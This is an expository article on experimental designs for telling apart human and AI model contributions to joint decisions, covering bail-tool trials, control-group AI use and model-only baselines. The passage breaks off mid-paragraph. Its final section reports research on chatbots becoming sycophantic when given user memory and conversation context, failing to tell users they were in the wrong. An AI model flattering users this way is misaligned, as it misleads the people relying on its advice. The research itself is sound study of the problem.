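# Experimental designs for separating human and model contributions to joint judgments

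## What it means to ask whose judgment a joint answer is

People now answer many questions with help from an AI model. A judge setting bail sees a recommendation from a risk score, a peer reviewer reads a chatbot's objections to a paper, and a paid annotator starts from a language model's label. An answer that a person gives after seeing a model's suggestion, or after working with the model, is a joint judgment. It may reflect what the person already wanted, what the model suggested, or a mixture of the two, and the answer looks the same in every case. Researchers in statistics and human-computer interaction have designed experiments to distinguish these cases. Most of these experiments compare the joint answer with what people choose alone or after a different suggestion.

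### A vote on a vacant lot

In a fictional example, a city asks 3,000 residents whether a vacant lot should become a playground (A) or a garden (B). The organisers randomly assign the residents to three groups of 1,000. The first group answers without a model, which gives the human-only baseline. Before answering, the second group reads a model's suggestion to build the playground, and the third reads a suggestion to plant the garden. The organisers also ask the model the same question 100 times with no person taking part, which gives the model-only baseline. They repeat the question because a language model can return different answers to it.

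| Who answers | Suggestion on the screen | Share choosing the playground (A) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 residents | none | 60% |
| 1,000 residents | playground (A) | 90% |
| 1,000 residents | garden (B) | 45% |
| The model alone, 100 samples | none | 90% |

Nine in ten residents who saw the playground suggestion agreed with it, and the model on its own picks the playground nine times in ten. The match is a coincidence and doesn't show that residents adopted the model's preference, because the first figure is a share of people who all read the same suggestion and the second is a share of repeated model runs. The agreement rate is also weaker evidence of the model's influence than it appears, since 60% of residents choose the playground without the model. Residents were sorted into groups at random, so the groups differ only by chance, and roughly 60% of those who saw the suggestion would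 have chosen the playground anyway.

Agreement is coincident if it would have occurred without the suggestion, and induced if it occurred only because of the suggestion. The 90% includes both kinds, and a resident's answer does not show which it is.

The same thing happens with real data. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received a risk tool's recommendation (cash bail or release without a deposit) in only some cases. The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in about 75% of cases when the judge saw it, and in about 70% when the judge did not. The difference is 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the 75% figure alone would greatly overstate the tool's influence.

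Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the person's own. They add that the level of reliance can't be defined when the two coincide. Applied to the vote, their definition leaves out every resident who already wanted what the screen proposed, but the organisers don't know who those residents are.

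### Potential answers

H is the answer a resident would give alone, J(A) is the answer the same resident would give after the playground suggestion, and J(B) is the answer they would give after the garden suggestion. These are the resident's potential answers, and we can usually observe only one of them. The idea comes from the potential-outcomes framework in statistics. Ben-Michael and colleagues use it in the same way when they write D(0) and D(1) for a judge's decision without and with the recommendation.

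Consider three residents, all in the group that saw the playground suggestion:

- Ana wants a playground whatever the screen says. H = A, J(A) = A, J(B) = A.
- Tom would choose the garden if left alone but goes along with suggestions. H = B, J(A) = A, J(B) = B.
- Chloe would choose the playground if left alone, and she goes along with suggestions too. H = A, J(A) = A, J(B) = B.

All three enter the same answer, A. Tom's agreement is induced, and the other two agreements are coincident. The suggestion did not change Chloe's answer, but she was hardly independent of it, because the opposite suggestion would have changed her answer. Each of the three represents a response type, a class of people who would all give the same answer as each other in any given condition. In an experiment, researchers observe groups, and each group contains a mix of these types.

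Asking every resident three times is a problem because the earlier rounds would influence the later ones. A resident who has read an argument for the playground and then answers "alone" is no longer giving H in the intended sense. Carry-over is the effect of earlier contact with a model on later answers, including answers given without it.

The model's own answer, M, is separate from all of these and from the suggestion. The third group read a case for the garden, which the model on its own proposes only one time in ten. J(B) is a person's response to a text on a screen, and it stays the same whether or not that text is typical of the model's output.

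### Four questions that people run together

"Whose judgment is it?" can mean at least four things:

- Did the model's presence change the answer?
- Did the content of its suggestion change the answer?
- How much of the result does each side account for?
- Does the person hold the result as their own?

The presence effect is the difference between an answer given with a suggestion, J(A) or J(B), and an answer given with none, H. The content effect is the difference between the answers given with each suggestion, J(A) and J(B). Either can occur without the other. Suppose the mere sight of an AI message made residents think harder about upkeep, and this pushed them towards the playground whichever option the message favoured. J(A) and J(B) would be equal, and both would differ from H. Or suppose a model recommended each option to half of the residents and shifted equal numbers of votes in each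 direction. The overall vote would match the human-only baseline, even though many individuals had changed sides.

Both questions ask what happens when someone introduces a cause. Asking why a particular resident chose the playground starts from a result and looks for its cause. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) traces the distinction to John Stuart Mill, who remarked in 1843 that the effects of causes are much easier to study than the causes of effects, and adds that statisticians have largely ignored his warning. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) states that a randomised trial identifies effects of causes. Such a trial can show how much an operation raises the chance of survival, but that doesn't settle whether a given survivor owes their life to it. In the vote, the random groups show how the suggestion changed the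 average. Whether it produced Tom's answer depends on Tom's H, which nobody saw.

The question about shares is harder, because even perfect data would not answer it. Tom's vote for the playground needed both the suggestion and his readiness to go along with one. If either had been missing, he would have voted for the garden. Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, works through the general problem using two advertisements. If a customer buys only after seeing both, neither ad sells anything alone and the entire sale is a joint effect. Even when every potential outcome is known, Weitze's framework then permits any split, from all the credit going to one ad to all of it going to the other. Weitze recommends reporting the whole range of defensible shares, which shrinks to one number only when the causes have no joint effects.

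Asking for shares does make sense in some cases. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, begins with one from classical physics, whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, where each force can be calculated from its own law. We have no comparable way to measure a resident's wish and a paragraph of advice in a common unit. Philosophers disagree about whether the causes of a single event can contribute to different degrees. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, argue that they can, partly because psychologists find that people reason that way.

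Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, used a language model to analyze 638 logs of people working with chatbots. It broke each user's goals into small requirements and judged which messages had introduced or prompted each one. By this count, the chatbots supplied 11–26% of the work of shaping goals and 96–99% of the work of carrying them out. Both figures describe the same conversations, so the chatbot's share depends on what one chooses to count. No user in those logs repeated the task without the chatbot, so the percentages record who contributed what but don't measure how the result would have differed without the chatbot.

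Asking people to estimate how much they and the model each contributed is not a reliable way to measure the split. Kim and colleagues showed 10 people an analysis of their own conversations, and the participants' ratings of who had contributed what moved by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. The researchers take this as evidence that people had misjudged their part. They may be right, but some participants may simply have deferred to the analysis, in which case their revised ratings would also be joint judgments.

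Knowing what caused a joint answer does not settle who owns it. The position paper *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) uses peer review as an example. One reviewer may take a criticism from a model, check it against the manuscript, come to agree with it and be able to defend it. Another may submit the same criticism without being able to explain it. A full record of who wrote what would look much the same for both. Ye concludes that such a record can show where a judgment came from but not whether the person has taken responsibility for it.

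Philosophers have studied a related problem, which they call authenticity. *Recommended Selves* (2026) treats authenticity as having several dimensions, so one person can be more authentic than another on one dimension and less on a different one. The first dimension comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished first-order desires (wanting the playground) from second-order desires (wanting to be someone who wants it). On a view like this, Tom's vote could be fully his own if, on reflection, he is glad the suggestion changed his mind. Conversely, a resident who never saw a suggestion may choose the playground out of habit and feel no attachment to the choice.

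### Preferences and factual judgments

Suppose the city had instead asked whether the same lot lies in a flood zone, which a survey map can settle. If 60% of residents answer correctly alone and 90% answer correctly after seeing a model's suggestion, the model helped. If the suggestion was wrong and people moved towards it, the model did harm. The playground vote also moved from 60% to 90%, but there is no comparable record for judging whether that change was an improvement or an error.

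Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, used nearly the same procedure for both kinds of question. Their 304 participants marked on a slider how far they believed a factual claim or agreed with an opinion, read an AI response, and then answered again. The AI was always right about the factual claims, so agreement with it was the same as accuracy, which rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. For the opinions, the researchers had the AI oppose the participant's first answer half of the time, so agreement started at 50.0% by design and rose to 65.2%.

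The two rises are close in size, at 16.7 and 15.2 points. For the facts, the rise is a gain in accuracy, but some of it may come from second thoughts alone, because every participant saw an AI response. The causal evidence is arguably cleaner for the opinions. The AI took each side equally often, so random changes of mind would have left agreement at 50%, and the rise points to the content of the responses. However, the opinion result doesn't show whether the answers improved. Wu and colleagues could pay a bonus for accuracy on the facts and drop ten people who scored below 50% on them, but they could do neither for opinions.

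Recording only which of two options people choose also misses some of a suggestion's effects. In 28.7% of responses across both tasks, people started on the AI's side and held that position more strongly afterwards, which a two-option measure would record as no change. When answers and advice are both numbers, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves from their first answer towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who starts at 20, reads advice of 80 and ends at 50 has a weight of 0.5. Calculating this weight doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it can't show whether 0.5 was too much.

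Much of the field's vocabulary depends on knowing the correct answer. Over-reliance usually means accepting an incorrect recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets out. Guo and colleagues can state a person's reliance level without ground truth, but they call that person over- or under-reliant by comparison with the level that earns the best expected score. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise needed an outcome, such as whether an arrested person later failed to appear in court, to report that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. From the 5.6 points of extra agreement alone, they could have reported that the decisions changed, but not whether they got better.

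Studies of preferences therefore tend to look for a substitute answer key, but the obvious candidates all have problems. Joint answers are already shaped by the model. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found that a model's measured performance on subjective labelling rose when the reference labels came from people who had seen a model's suggestions. Using the human-only baseline, H, as the key avoids this influence but counts every departure from H as contamination, even when a suggestion reminds a resident of something she cares about and had forgotten. It also assumes that H expresses a preference the resident already had, whereas people sometimes form one while answering, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*. The 60% is what residents choose when nobody suggests anything, so it is a useful point of comparison but not necessarily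 a measure of what they really want.

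## Finding out what people would decide without the model

The human-only baseline in the playground vote came from 1,000 residents who saw no suggestion. Researchers can also get a baseline from the people who do see suggestions, by asking them at another time or by hiding the suggestion on some of their questions. Each method substitutes another answer for the one the same person would have given alone on this occasion.

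### Three sources of a baseline

The simplest method is to randomly assign people to a group that sees the model's suggestions or a group that doesn't. Apart from the suggestions, the groups then differ only by chance, provided that people stay in their group and don't influence each other. If a resident reads the model's case for the playground and repeats it to a neighbour in the no-model group, the model affects the baseline too. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) suggest randomising whole sites instead of individuals when this is likely.

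A study can also compare people with themselves by having residents answer a question alone, then again after seeing the model's suggestion. This removes stable differences between people, so the study needs fewer participants. But the second answer always comes later, so local news, second thoughts or boredom can change it, and any such change becomes part of the model's measured effect. A crossover study addresses this by randomising the order, so that half of the people start with suggestions and half without. However, half of the unaided answers then come from people who have just used the model, so the comparison is fair only if that experience has no lasting effect.

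Researchers can also randomise case by case. Each person answers many questions, and the researchers randomly choose, for each one, whether to show the model's suggestion. This may be the only option when there are very few people to study, such as a single judge. It works only if a suggestion on one question doesn't affect the answer to the next.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised or before-and-after trials of algorithmic advice, published between January 2023 and June 2026. The researchers randomised people in 69% of the trials, individual decisions in 19%, and groups of people in 4%. Another 21 trials randomised nothing and had everyone decide first without the algorithm and then with it. These counts are approximate, because an AI tool did the first round of screening and extraction, and the one human reviewer made 64 corrections to the unit of randomisation alone. Wang and Baiocchi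 also searched for trials about the quality of decisions, so they probably missed most studies of preferences.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving the no-model group the same interface with the AI features switched off, so that the comparison doesn't also include the effect of a better layout. In the vote, all three groups would see the same map and photographs. But a suggestion still gives people something extra to read, and a study with only one suggestion can't separate the effect of the extra thinking it prompts from the effect of its content.

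### The presence effect in the vote

For the playground suggestion, the presence effect is 90% − 60% = 30 percentage points. The standard error of a difference between two independent shares gives an idea of how far chance could have moved that figure:

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000) = √0.00033 ≈ 0.018

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.6 points, on each side of the estimate, so it runs from about 26 to 34 points. The same calculation for the garden suggestion gives 45% − 60% = −15 points, with an interval from about −19 to −11.

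The model's effect on the vote therefore depends on what it suggests. To estimate the overall effect of letting residents consult the model, the city should weight the two results by how often the model makes each suggestion. The model proposes the playground nine times in ten, so the average effect is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (−15) = 25.5 points.

The formula treats the 1,000 answers in each group as independent. If 50 residents had each answered 20 questions, the interval would usually have to be wider, because answers from the same person tend to resemble each other.

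### A judge with and without a recommendation

Ben-Michael and colleagues use case-by-case randomisation to compare three ways of deciding: a human alone, a human with an AI recommendation, and the AI alone. Their data cover 1,891 first arrests in the Dane County trial. The judge saw the tool's recommendation in 948 of these cases and decided without it in the other 943. The researchers computed the recommendation for every case, including those where they hid it, so they could measure how often the judge agreed with the tool without seeing it, which was about 70% of the time.

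That record is useful for another reason. The counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues report show how an overall average can hide an effect:

| What the tool recommended | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
| Release without a deposit | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| All cases | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |

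In the bottom row, the recommendation seems to make no difference. In the rows above it, the judge moved towards the tool's recommendation whichever option it favoured, and the two movements nearly cancelled out. The 8-point rise has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, and the 3-point fall could be due to chance. Still, preference studies with suggestions on both sides should split their results this way, which doesn't require a correct answer.

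To judge whether the decisions got better, Ben-Michael and colleagues define the correct decision by what the arrested person would do if released without a deposit. Releasing someone who then commits a new offence is a false negative, and setting cash bail for someone who would not have offended is a false positive. The total cost of a way of deciding is

R = (share of false negatives) + ℓ × (share of false positives)

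where ℓ is how bad an unnecessary bail order is compared with a release that ends in a new offence.

Nobody can see what people would have done if the judge had released them on other terms, so researchers can't count the false positives. They can still work out how the recommendation changes the number. Suppose that 70 in every 100 arrested people would not reoffend if released. Randomisation makes this number about the same in the groups with and without the recommendation. If the judge releases 55 of those 70 without the recommendation and 53 with it, the judge has set unnecessary bail for 15 people in the first case and 17 in the second. The difference is 2, and it would still be 2 if the unknown total were 65 or 80.

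This reasoning depends on single-blinding, which in this trial means that the arrested person doesn't know whether the judge saw a recommendation. If the judge told people that a computer had rated them as dangerous, the news itself might change how they behaved, and the recommendation would then affect the outcome other than through the judge's decision.

Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rates. The tool did not decide any cases alone in the trial, so the researchers could calculate only a range for AI-alone decisions, but the tool alone would still have produced more unnecessary bail orders than the judge did. The judge alone was clearly preferable once ℓ reached 1.78, and the comparison was inconclusive at lower values. Llama3, a general-purpose language model given the same inputs, was also harsher than the judge. These results come from interim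 data on about 40% of the enrolled cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method.

Researchers studying preferences can still randomize whether people see the model's suggestions, record the hidden ones and compare agreement rates. They can't calculate error rates or rank the human, the AI and the combination, because those measures require a correct answer. Single-blinding is unnecessary if the study ends when people give their answers. It would matter if the city asked residents a year later how much they liked the playground, because hearing that an AI recommended it might change their ratings.

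The analysis also assumes that a recommendation in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues made this more plausible by including only first arrests, so no one appears twice. But the judge still saw the tool's output in half the cases and could have learned from it how the tool rates people. An earlier analysis of the trial tested for such an effect and found none, though Wang and Baiocchi point out that its authors acknowledged the test may have been too weak to detect one.

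### When earlier suggestions change later answers

If the judge did learn to make decisions similar to the tool's recommendations, the 70% agreement without the recommendation would already include some of the tool's influence, and the 5.6-point difference would understate that influence. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that make this kind of carry-over measurable.

Suppose the city votes on ten vacant lots, one a week, and an assistant suggests a playground each time. Let Y(past, now) be the share of residents who would choose the playground in the tenth vote. "Past" is 1 if they had the assistant in all nine earlier votes and 0 if they had it in none. "Now" is 1 if they have it for the tenth vote and 0 if they don't. The four shares, again fictional, are Y(0,0) = 60%, Y(0,1) = 90%, Y(1,1) = 80% and Y(1,0) = 66%.

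| Effect | Formula | Tenth vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate (δ) | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | 90 − 60 = 30 points |
| Habituation (Δ) | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 80 − 90 = −10 points |
| Global (τ) | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 80 − 60 = 20 points |
| Skilling (λ) | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 66 − 60 = 6 points |

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, here 30 − 10 = 20. The habituation effect is negative because the assistant sways these residents less after weeks of use. A study of first-time users would find an effect of 30 points, but a city that kept the assistant for ten weeks would see 20. If the organisers took their baseline by switching the assistant off for people who had used it for nine weeks, they would get 14 points, because those people still choose the playground 66% of the time.

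Wang and Baiocchi chose the name "skilling" because they study decisions that can be right or wrong. In their setting, a negative λ means people have become worse at deciding alone. With preferences, λ is the carry-over into unaided answers, and its sign shows which way those answers moved.

To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a staggered trial that they call a stepped double wedge. Some people always have the assistant, some never do, and others gain or lose it at a randomly chosen point. In the tenth vote, Y(0,1) comes from residents who gain the assistant that week, and Y(1,0) comes from residents who lose it that week. In earlier weeks, people who have not yet switched can be counted in the always or never group. The drawback is that ten votes need 20 different schedules, with few people on each. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that a simple two-group trial is better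 for estimating only the global effect.

If people adapt to the model, case-by-case randomisation can't recover the global effect, because almost nobody in such a study has seen all of the earlier suggestions or none of them. If residents are randomly shown the suggestion half of the time, then by the tenth vote a typical resident has seen about half of the earlier ones, even if that resident counts as unaided for the tenth.

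Suppose that seeing a suggestion raises agreement by 20 points, and that habit adds as many as 20 more, in proportion to how often the person has seen suggestions before. If residents always had the assistant, agreement would eventually rise by 40 points. In the case-by-case study, the habit only half develops, so the measured difference is 30 points.

Wang and Baiocchi derive the general formula for accuracy. In a long experiment where reliance grows like this, the estimate falls short of the global effect by

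(1 − p) × (2μ − 1) × β

where p is the share of questions with a suggestion, μ is the share of suggestions that are correct and β is the full strength of the habit. If the outcome is agreement, the middle factor drops out and the shortfall is (1 − p)β, which is the missing 10 points above. The error goes the other way when people grow tired of a tool that makes mistakes. They see it less often in the study than they would in daily use, so they tire of it less, and the study overstates the effect.

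A biased design can still be the better choice for a small study. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing reliance, the staggered trial needed more than about 175 people to give the more accurate estimate of the global effect when the habit was strong (β = 0.2), and more than about 3,700 when it was weak (β = 0.05). The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers. I take this as a reason to use two plain groups when there are enough people, and to keep case-by-case randomisation for studies like the one in Dane County.

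Only 51 of the 274 trials (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lingered after the assistance ended, although all 274 gave some participants assistance more than once. The formal results assume a fixed algorithm that recommends a single action. Wang and Baiocchi place language models outside that scope, partly because a chatbot and its user can each adapt to the other. The four comparisons still make sense for a chatbot, but the habituation effect would mix changes in the person with changes in the chatbot.

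### Control groups that use chatbots anyway

A no-model group gives a human-only baseline only if its members don't consult a model on their own. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) checked this on Prolific, where researchers recruit paid participants. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to 712,930 study submissions. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions. Most of the workers (68%) had used it for at least one submission, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

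Of the affected submissions, 55% involved a subjective answer, such as an attitude or a preference, and 53% involved a choice, a rating or another short fixed answer. The 1% figure may be too low, because three-quarters of these workers also regularly used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. But it may be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample was a weekly ChatGPT user.

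Outside AI use of 1% would have a negligible effect on the playground vote, but other tasks attract far more. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of the control group in a randomised experiment used AI. The researchers looked at participants who left the experiment's page during the task. They found direct evidence of AI use for 6% of the control group and inferred it for another 7% from sudden jumps in text length. Neither check would have caught someone who read a chatbot's answer off a phone.

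The study's main estimates are intent-to-treat, meaning they compare people by assigned group, regardless of what they then did. The study describes these estimates as conservative because outside AI use makes the control group more like the treated group. For preferences, that is true only when the outside chatbot pushes people the same way as the study's suggestion. Suppose 13% of the no-model residents ask a chatbot about the lot, and 90% of them then choose the playground. The baseline rises from 60% to about 64%. The study would then underestimate the effect of the playground suggestion (26 points instead of 30) and overestimate the effect of the garden suggestion (−19 points instead of −15).

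In a laboratory, researchers can prevent much of this AI use. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) let its control group use Google but blocked the major chatbot sites and switched off the AI summaries in search results. Online, researchers mostly have to detect AI use instead. The trial guidelines advise deciding in advance what counts as compliance and logging what participants do. But a vote that takes two clicks leaves no text to inspect, and asking people afterwards is a weak check. When Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 other Prolific workers, 11% said they had ever used AI on a study, and a method that conceals individual answers raised this only to 14%. About 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT weekly, and if they behaved like the 408 workers whose histories the researchers read, the true figure would be above 40%. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference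 in behaviour rather than underreporting, because the 408 were very active, averaging about 1,700 submissions each.

### People who refuse to work without AI

Participants can also distort a baseline by avoiding work without the model. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found this in a study of experienced software developers (METR, 2026). The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and the study randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left some tasks off the list because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.

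In some experiments, developers list their tasks, and each task is then randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. If a developer leaves a task off the list, the two groups of tasks remain comparable, but they no longer represent the developer's work. The groups stop being comparable if a developer abandons a task after learning that AI is off limits, because the unfinished tasks are missing only from the group without AI.

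METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers who had also taken part in its earlier study, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. It thinks this probably underestimates the time saved, but considers the data unreliable. Lower pay than in the earlier study probably also deterred some developers from joining. Randomising developers instead of tasks would make it harder for them to withhold particular tasks, but METR expects that even more developers would refuse to join and that the study would be less able to detect an effect.

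Few residents would refuse to choose between a playground and a garden without the model. Participants are more likely to drop out when the judgment takes hours, such as ranking fifty grant applications, and those who rely on a model most are the most likely to leave. It helps to set the questions in advance and not to advertise an assistant that half of the participants won't get. The study should also report how many people started and finished in each group.

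### People who answer differently when asked twice

People sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the model. Comparing separate groups can account for this, because the noise affects both. It becomes a problem when researchers ask the same person before and after a suggestion and attribute every change to the model. They can correct for this by asking another randomly chosen group twice without the model.

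Suppose a city asks two groups of 1,000 residents to choose between a playground and a garden in two rounds. In the first round, 600 people in each group choose the playground and 400 choose the garden. Before the second round, one group sees the model's suggestion to choose the playground, and the other sees no suggestion.

| Before the second round | Moved from garden to playground | Moved from playground to garden | Final vote for the playground |
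| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No suggestion | 60 of 400 | 60 of 600 | 600 |
| Playground suggestion | 320 of 400 | 20 of 600 | 900 |

In the repeat group, 60 residents moved to the playground with no suggestion, so the organisers can credit the suggestion with only 260 of the 320 moves to the playground that followed it. Without the repeat group, they would have credited it with all 320. The suggestion also seems to have kept some people from leaving the playground, since 20 moved away instead of 60. The 260 extra arrivals and 40 fewer departures add up to the difference of 300 votes, or 30 points, between the separate groups.

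The noise is especially misleading when researchers look only at people who first disagreed with the model, as Guo and colleagues' definition of reliance requires. By that measure, 80% of the 400 garden voters followed the suggestion. But 15% of the 400 would have switched to the playground without any advice, since some of them usually lean towards it and happened to pick the garden that day. The 21 before-and-after trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review had no randomised group for measuring such changes.

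The gap between the two rounds should be the same in both groups. If it is short, people may repeat their first answer from memory and seem more consistent than they are. If it is long, some will have changed their minds for good reasons, and the repeat group's results will include those changes as well as the noise.

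## Finding out what the model would decide without the person

In the playground vote, the model alone chose the playground 90 times out of 100. This baseline depends on how the organisers asked the question, and it could change if the model knew something about the resident.

### Why one answer is not enough

If the city let every resident consult this model, nine in ten would see the playground suggestion (after which 90% choose the playground) and one in ten would see the garden suggestion (after which 45% do). The expected vote for the playground is therefore

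0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 45% = 85.5%

An organiser who asked the model only once would probably get the playground, assume that every resident would see that suggestion, and predict a vote of 90%. One time in ten the model would suggest the garden instead, and the prediction would be 45%. With 100 samples, the standard error of the model's 90% rate of suggesting the playground is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 3 points. That puts the predicted vote between about 83% and 88%, before counting the uncertainty in the residents' figures.

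*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how consistent language models are when they act as judges. A single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about 3 trials on average, and reaching 95% took 11. For the 15 questions with the least consistent verdicts, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and on the hardest questions 50 trials were not enough for 95%. These trial counts are for finding the model's most common answer. The city also needs to know how often the model gives the other answer, because its occasional garden suggestions lower the vote from 90% to 85.5%.

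Some researchers remove the variation. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models' stated and revealed preferences, used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. This makes measurements easy to repeat, but a model that suggests the playground 90% of the time under ordinary sampling would probably suggest it every time under greedy decoding, and the city would again predict 90%. The baseline should use the same settings as the assistant that people will consult.

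### Matching the conditions

The model should get the same information as the residents, including the map and the photographs. If it also gets a soil survey that residents never saw, any gap between the two baselines will partly reflect the survey.

Wording and option order are harder to match, because there are many reasonable ways to ask. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) tested two systems, Jev and Laya, on sorting short texts into categories. Listing the same categories in a different order changed Laya's answer in 62–77% of comparisons and Jev's in 6–20%. For Jev, reordering moved the probabilities about four times as much as repeating an identical request. A thousand samples in one order could therefore give a very precise estimate of a result that might change with a different order.

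The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means putting each option first half of the time. However, a model that always picks the first option would then choose the playground 50% of the time and look indifferent. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) calls this position lock. Researchers can spot it by reporting results for the two orders separately. They should also ask in the language participants use, since the same study found that translating 18 dilemmas into English shifted eight models' choice probabilities by about 20 points on average.

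The wording can interact with the order too. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), models seemed to favour the first option more strongly when prompts were phrased as commands. It therefore makes sense to cross the two factors, as *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) does by running every prompt in both orders with repeated calls. The city could divide its 100 calls among five wordings and two orders, with ten repeats of each combination. The repeats would show how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), which collected 12,000 answers about uses for plastic bottles, such variation made up 10.56–33.70% of the total. A researcher with one answer per prompt could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the wording.

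Varying the prompt's wording shows whether the model's lean towards the playground depends on the phrasing. The 85.5% forecast, however, requires the rate at which the model suggests each option with the exact prompt that the city's assistant uses. If this rate differs from the rate across varied wordings, the study should report both.

Researchers also need to use the same model version throughout a study. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) sampled nine models' preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable choices stabilized quickly, but the models disagreed with each other, and the choice of model affected the results more than the wording did. A provider that replaces the model halfway through a study can therefore change the baseline.

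A change in model version is easy to miss when a study requests "the latest version". The main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did this and didn't log which version answered. A separate check that day logged the same version for all 2,250 requests, so the results are probably sound, but a longer study couldn't assume that the version stayed the same. A response cache can also make a model look perfectly consistent, because it returns stored copies of earlier answers. The researchers bypassed the cache when they repeated one model's judgments, and 71 of 82 matched.

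The study should generate and store a suggestion even when it doesn't show one, as in the Dane County trial. With a language model, researchers have to create this record on purpose. It's best to do so when the suggestion would have appeared, using the same prompt and model version, because running the model months later may produce a different suggestion.

### A prior score in the prompt

Small additions to a prompt can also change a model's answers. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. The baseline prompt contained the task, the text and the scoring guide. A second version added that the text was a revision. A third also gave an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random from between 0 and 3.99. The prior score was unrelated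 to the text's quality, but the prompt presented it as a real earlier evaluation.

The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of model, text, condition and temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. They used four temperatures, for a total of 192,000 calls, and 185,271 of these returned a usable score. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the prior score than in the baseline condition, and the 95% intervals for these drops excluded zero. The eighth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no clear change. The drop was only 0.025 points for Llama-3.3-70B but 0.706 for Claude-4.5-Sonnet, whose acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points.

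The interval for Claude-4.5-Sonnet is wide despite the many calls, running from a drop of 0.245 to a drop of 1.139. Kapetanovic and colleagues calculated it by resampling the 20 texts, because repeated calls on one text show only how the model scores that text. Similarly, if the city collects 100 answers about one vacant lot, it still won't know what the model would suggest for other lots.

The effect also appeared when the model chose between categories. GPT-4.1 relabelled 219 items from a messaging company, all of which an earlier classifier had labelled correctly. When the prompt included a wrong prior label, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. An instruction to ignore the metadata removed the average loss in this test. In the scoring test, the researchers tried the instruction on only one text, and it didn't reduce the drop in scores.

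Every prior score was below the acceptance threshold, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high score would raise ratings. The attempt number may also account for part of the drop, since it appeared only alongside the score. Either way, if the software passes a resident's first answer to the model as background, the model's suggestion may already reflect that answer and so may not work as a model-only baseline.

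### When the suggestion depends on the user

Many assistants are designed to receive information about their users. They normally receive the conversation so far, and they may also store a profile of each person. The question of what the model would decide without the person therefore has at least three versions.

| What the model receives | What the baseline estimates |
| --- | --- |
| The question alone | What the model would suggest to a stranger |
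| The question and the user's profile | What it would suggest to this person before they discuss the question |
| The question, any profile and the conversation so far | What it would suggest to this person at this point |

The baseline with no user context is best for comparing models or describing a model's general lean. Adding the user's profile shows how much stored information changes the suggestion. Including the conversation brings the baseline closest to what the person would see, but also makes it the least independent of them, because they wrote half of the conversation.

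Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) ran all three versions in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students and summarized each student's conversations in a memory profile. Five models then answered ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The researchers counted how often a model failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

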